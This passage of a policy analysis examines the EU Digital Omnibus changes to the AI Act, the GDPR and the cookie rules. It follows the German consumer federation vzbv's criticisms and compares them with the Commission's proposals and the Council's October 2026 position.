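eco, the German internet industry association, wanted the delay extended to these models. Their duties had already applied since August 2025, so this would have meant suspending rules in force. The shortage of standards was also a weaker excuse here, because the Act lets model providers rely on a code of practice in the meantime.

The legislators left Articles 53 and 55 unchanged but removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice for general-purpose AI models generally binding across the EU. Instead, the Commission must assess whether a code covers the duties in the two articles and publish its conclusion.

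Elsewhere, they strengthened the indirect protection a little. Under Article 25, a bank that turned a general chatbot into a credit scorer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply documentation and disclose known limitations and ways the system fails. The amended article sets out these duties in more detail. But the original provider can avoid them by clearly stating that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

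The Commission's AI Office will also become responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, such as a chatbot by the company that trained the model. If a national authority asks it to act against such a system, the office should say within four months whether it will. BEUC, vzbv's European umbrella group, supported a stronger AI Office in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on condition that it had safeguards, transparency and enough resources, warning that "one bottleneck should not replace another."

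### Prohibited practices

vzbv thought Article 5 was already too weak. It wrote that the prohibitions contain "wide loopholes" through which companies can manipulate and exploit large groups of consumers, but it did not identify the loopholes. One is probably that manipulation is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. If a shopping app manipulates a million customers into spending five euros too much each, it is unclear whether the losses add up to significant harm. Another is probably that the ban on exploiting weaknesses covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so it may not cover an app that targets people who are lonely or recently bereaved.

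The legislators added two prohibitions to Article 5, which the Commission had not proposed to weaken. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for both.

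A provider breaks these rules if it sells a system for this purpose. It also breaks them if such output is foreseeable, users can reproduce it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Those measures can include filters, training the model to refuse, and acting on reports of misuse. A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system to make such material.

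The duty on providers is especially important because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a crime under national law but is not a deployer, so the AI Act can apply to that case only through the company that offers the app.

These prohibitions protect people from serious abuse, and they fit vzbv's registered aim of updating Article 5 regularly. They do not address vzbv's complaint about commercial manipulation. The legislators left the older prohibitions on manipulation and exploitation unchanged, including the condition of significant harm.

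## What vzbv criticised in the GDPR and cookie changes

In October 2025 vzbv opposed changes to the GDPR, as it did to the AI Act, writing that the GDPR "is a proven legal framework and should not be reopened". It wanted data protection authorities to interpret the law uniformly, enforce it strictly and have enough staff, and it wanted small firms to get guidance and templates instead of exemptions. It pointed out that the Commission's own reviews in 2020 and 2024 had found no need for structural reform. It warned that even the smallest amendment could become a "gateway" to much larger cuts.

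The Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR five weeks after the close of a call for evidence that had not announced any. In its paper of 12 December 2025, vzbv argued that the draft must have existed eight weeks before publication, when the call was still open. The Commission had also done no impact assessment and had bypassed its own GDPR expert group, which exists for such cases. vzbv described the Commission's "reality checks" as unbalanced and shaped by business interests.

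This complaint is strong where a change affects the whole law, as the new definition of personal data would. But vzbv goes too far when it writes that the Commission took the changes out of the ordinary legislative process by calling them technical. Parliament and the Council decide on this proposal as they do on most EU laws, although the Commission skipped the preparation.

### When data count as personal

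The GDPR protects only personal data, so a narrower definition would weaken every right in it. The Commission proposed that information should count as personal data only for a holder that can identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The same record could then be personal data at one company and not at another. A new Article 41a would let the Commission set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain holders.

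Suppose a woman has an account with a weather app. The app company stores her email address together with her phone's advertising ID, a string of characters that advertisers use to recognise the device. It sends the ID and her location to a data broker, but not her email address. The broker adds data from other apps about the same ID, concludes that she is pregnant and sells the profile to an online shop. The shop knows her name because she has an account there too.

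Today the broker would find it hard to deny that it holds personal data. The GDPR lists online identifiers among the things that can make a person identifiable. It also counts "singling out", which means recognising one person among many without knowing their name, and it takes account of what other companies could do to identify her. Under the Commission's text, the broker could reply that it has no name and no realistic way to find one. The data would not become personal for the broker merely because a later recipient, the shop, can identify her.

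If this argument succeeded, she could not require the company that compiled the profile to give her a copy or delete it. vzbv also saw a circular problem, because she would first have to show that the broker can identify her, and the evidence for that usually comes from the broker's answer to a request for access.

The broker might lose anyway, because the Commission wanted to add its sentences to the existing definition of personal data, which would still mention online identifiers. A court could decide that a company that recognises a phone every day has identified its owner. vzbv's prediction of years of legal uncertainty is therefore more likely to come true than its prediction that tracking IDs would fall outside the law.

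The Commission and vzbv both rely on the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which concerned coded comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy. The Commission takes the ruling to mean that pseudonymised data are not always personal for everyone. If a holder who cannot identify anyone passes the data to someone who can, the Commission considers them personal only for the recipient. vzbv reads the ruling as confirming a case-by-case test that weighs cost, time, technology and the means available to third parties. In its view, pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR only in narrow exceptions, and they become personal again when passed to someone who can identify the person.

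vzbv accepts that pseudonymised data is sometimes not personal data for a recipient, but the two readings conflict over the broker's sale to the shop. *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“* (Hense and Wagner, 2025), a legal opinion that vzbv commissioned from two lawyers, cites an earlier judgment, *OC* (C-479/22 P). According to the opinion, the judgment holds that information falls under the GDPR for the original holder if the recipients can identify the person. If that is right, the Commission's sentence on later recipients would change the law that it was supposed to codify.

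The Council did not adopt the Commission's definition. Its position of October 2026 keeps the GDPR's existing wording but adds an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. Under this article, the data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the person, but passing them to someone who can counts as processing personal data. The broker in the example might fall outside the GDPR while it only stores the profile, but not when it sells the profile to the shop. This is close to vzbv's reading of *SRB*. The Council also wants the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the data protection authorities, to explain what good pseudonymisation requires, much as vzbv had suggested in April 2026. vzbv could be pleased with this position, but it disappointed the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, which complains in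 *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is backing away from simplification.

Two smaller changes would limit what people can find out about their data. Companies could refuse a request for access if they had reason to believe it served a purpose other than data protection. They could also skip the initial privacy notice more often, if they could assume the customer already knew the basics. vzbv wants both changes deleted, partly because people who ask a credit bureau for their data often want a loan as well as a correct record.

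### Training AI on personal data

Article 88c would confirm that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. vzbv accepts this in principle. Companies can already rely on legitimate interest if they pass the GDPR's balancing test, as the EDPB confirmed in 2024.

German courts have disagreed about how strict this test is. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed Meta to train AI on this basis. In August the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig indicated that the training probably breached the rules on sensitive data, and noted that people without an account had no realistic chance of learning about it and objecting. Both were interim proceedings, so the main legal questions remain open.

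Article 88c lists safeguards, including data minimisation, more transparency and an unconditional right to object. That right would be a real gain, as Hense and Wagner acknowledge, because people who object now generally have to give reasons relating to their own situation.

vzbv's main criticism is that an objection to AI training may come too late. Once a model has learned from someone's data, developers can hardly remove that data, and if the model is free to download, there may be many copies. The proposal sets no notice period and provides no procedure for people without an account, such as someone in a friend's holiday photo. Some other safeguards appear only in the recitals, which help courts interpret a law but create no duties. One recital tells developers to respect technical signals against copying, such as a website's robots.txt file. Only a site's operator can set such a signal,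 so someone who posts on Instagram cannot use one.

Hense and Wagner also warn of an "unlimited special legal zone", as heise online's *Expert* translates it. Article 88c uses the AI Act's very broad definition of an AI system and covers any processing "in the context of" developing or operating one. Their example is a program that scores online shoppers who want to pay later. Tracking on credit comparison sites and checkout data could both count as context.

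Article 88c reduces this concern because it keeps the balancing test and adds safeguards to it. A shop could not escape the GDPR by labelling its visitor statistics as AI. The lawyers' own draft is similarly broad, since it applies to the "development and use" of AI systems.

That draft, a new Article 6a of the GDPR, would replace the general test with a separate legal basis for AI. It sets these conditions:

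- The company proves that synthetic or anonymised data would not serve its purpose.
- It tells people about the risks at least three months before it starts.
- Everyone, with or without an account, can object without giving reasons.
- Technical measures stop the system from reproducing personal data and make people harder to identify.
- Parents must consent to the use of data about children under 18, who can object for themselves within a year of coming of age.

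vzbv adopted these demands in substance and referred to the draft for the wording. They address the problem of late objections directly. But under the draft, a company must also prove that it uses only the data of people whom it has informed. A social network can send its users a message, whereas a start-up that copies public web pages cannot reach everyone named on them. The rule would come close to banning training on web data and would be easiest for large platforms to meet. Yet Pop, vzbv's executive director, accuses the Commission of favouring exactly those companies.

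#### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on health, religion, political views and similar matters, with a few exceptions. The Commission wants to add another, Article 9(2)(k), for sensitive data that remain in an AI system or its training data by accident. The developer must first try to avoid collecting such data and must remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must at least keep the data out of the system's answers and away from third parties.

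vzbv wants this exception deleted. It cites case law under which a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under the prohibition if nobody can separate it from the rest. Its lawyers add that the exception turns data protection upside down: the more data a company collects, the harder they are to check and the easier it becomes to justify keeping them. People would also lose a basis for claiming damages, because the company would no longer be breaking Article 9.

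The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) took a different view in its *Stellungnahme zu den Bestimmungen über künstliche Intelligenz im Digitalomnibuspaket* (2026), welcoming the exception in principle because existing exceptions rarely fit how companies develop AI. It notes that no software can reliably find all sensitive data in a large collection, because some data may be recognisable as sensitive only from context. A delivery address, for instance, can reveal an illness if the parcel contains medicine. The association wants the safeguards to match the state of the art, and it doubts that filters can keep all sensitive data out of a model's answers. It supports the aim of Article 88c but thinks a recital would be enough.

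vzbv has no good answer to the problem of detection. It refers developers to the existing exceptions, and its lawyers' Article 6a expressly leaves Article 9 untouched. A company could therefore meet every condition for the new legal basis and still break the law because of one overlooked remark about someone's health.

The Council largely sided with the Commission, and vzbv did not get the separate legal basis it wanted. The Council's text allows AI development and operation on the basis of legitimate interest and keeps a narrow exception for leftover sensitive data. According to Cornelißen, safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. If this means the ordinary right in Article 21(1), people would again have to give reasons for objecting, and the Council's text would be weaker than the Commission's on this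 point. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb sees "massive loopholes for AI" in the Council's text. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose country held the Council presidency, defended the overall position as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

### Cookies and browser signals

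vzbv had wanted cookie reform from the start, and it supported part of the Commission's proposal. Article 88a would move the cookie rule into the GDPR wherever access to a device involves personal data. Websites would still normally need consent, but not to measure their audience in aggregate or to protect the security of a service or device. Users could refuse everything else with one click, and the website could not ask again for six months.

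vzbv called the single click progress but objected to the move itself. The ePrivacy rule applies as soon as someone accesses the device, and vzbv regards this as the right point to stop an intrusion. It also found the exemptions too vague. Its example for security is the Sony rootkit, software that the music company secretly installed on customers' computers in the name of copy protection. A recital would even let companies reuse data from exempted cookies on the basis of legitimate interest, which could open the way to profiling.

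Article 88b was the part that vzbv liked best. Users could set their choice once, for example in the browser, which would then send it to every website automatically. vzbv had asked for binding signals of this kind in October. It nevertheless expected the banners to stay "for an unforeseeable time", for three reasons:

- The duty would start only once European standards existed, and there was no deadline for writing them.
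- Media services would not have to obey the signals. vzbv feared that this exemption could cover lifestyle sites and streaming services as well as newspapers.
- If the new definition made many device data non-personal, Article 88a would not apply to them. The old consent rule would, and so would its banners.

vzbv also opposed letting the browser give consent automatically, since nobody can make an informed choice about companies and purposes they do not yet know. It wanted the signal to express only refusals and objections. Its criticism of the six-month bar is less convincing. vzbv argued that a website must store a lasting identifier to remember a refusal by someone without an account. But a cookie that says only "refused", in the same form for every visitor, identifies nobody. vzbv is right, however, that users who clear their cookies would see the question again.

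The Council kept the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive, as vzbv wanted, but dropped the browser signals:

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | vzbv | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule belongs | Mostly in the GDPR | ePrivacy Directive | ePrivacy Directive |
| Audience measurement without consent | If aggregated | Only with strict limits and a right to object | If anonymous and aggregated, with no sharing or other use; separate rules for media |
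| Bar on asking again after a refusal | Six months | Doubted that it would work | Four months |
| Browser signals | Yes, with an exemption for media | Yes, binding on everyone, for refusals and objections only | No |

The limits on audience measurement partly meet vzbv's demand that companies not reuse the data. But the Council also added exemptions for advertising. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, websites could measure advertisements that match the content of the page, and limit how often a visitor sees the same one, without asking for consent. The German government thought even a four-month wait before websites could ask again was too long. It wanted three months, with exceptions that would let websites ask sooner, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

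vzbv's preferred solution is to ban tracking and profiling for advertising altogether. Companies would have much less reason to show banners, and users would no longer have to defend themselves website by website. Advertisers could still place a car advertisement next to a car review. This would do more to reduce banners than any of the exemptions, but neither the October nor the December paper estimates what it would cost news sites and other services that depend on advertising.

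### The survey on trust

vzbv supports its economic argument, that data protection creates trust and trust creates business, with a survey it commissioned from the research firm eye square. The firm questioned 1,000 internet users aged 16 and over online from 21 to 31 October 2025. Of these, 63% said that they trust companies more with their data if the GDPR applies to them, and 87% said that being able to trust a company with their data matters to them before they use its services. vzbv gives a maximum margin of error of three percentage points.

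These figures show that people value data protection and associate the GDPR with it, but not how they would react to the Omnibus. The survey ended almost three weeks before the Commission published its proposals, and it recorded what people say, which may differ from what they do. Someone who values trust may still use a service they distrust because their friends are on it. The survey also cannot show whether users would notice a change in the definition of personal data.

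vzbv also cites a Commission survey from 2023 in which 70% of consumers were worried about how companies use and share their data. By then the GDPR had applied for five years, so a strict law had evidently not been enough to reassure them. This fits vzbv's call for better enforcement better than its claim that the law itself creates trust.

### From "do not reopen" to 54 pages of amendments

vzbv had opposed reopening the GDPR, but by December 2025 it was asking for a new legal basis to be added to it. On 13 April 2026 it published 54 pages of amendments to the Commission's text. It still wanted to delete many of the changes, including the new definition of personal data, but it now offered replacements too. For example, it proposed replacing Article 41a with EDPB guidelines on pseudonymisation, building on a compromise from Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency. The Commission would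 also broaden the definition of scientific research to include commercial innovation. vzbv wanted to leave that definition to a separate review of EU digital law.

Two sets of amendments went beyond the Commission's proposal. The first would prohibit advertising and profiling based on children's data. The second would make manufacturers of digital products and services responsible for building in data protection, and liable if they don't. This duty now falls on the company that uses the data. A small shop that buys its customer software has little influence over how the software works, so the change could both relieve small firms and protect consumers.

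The change of approach makes tactical sense, because once the Commission had opened the GDPR to changes, vzbv could influence the text only by proposing its own wording. But vzbv can no longer argue that the law needs no structural reform, since making manufacturers liable would be one. In the same paper, vzbv repeats its demand for evidence and a full impact assessment before any reform, which applies to its own additions as well.

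Parliament has not yet adopted a position that can be compared with these demands. Parliament is vzbv's remaining chance to have the browser signals restored and stricter conditions attached to AI training before the trilogue begins.
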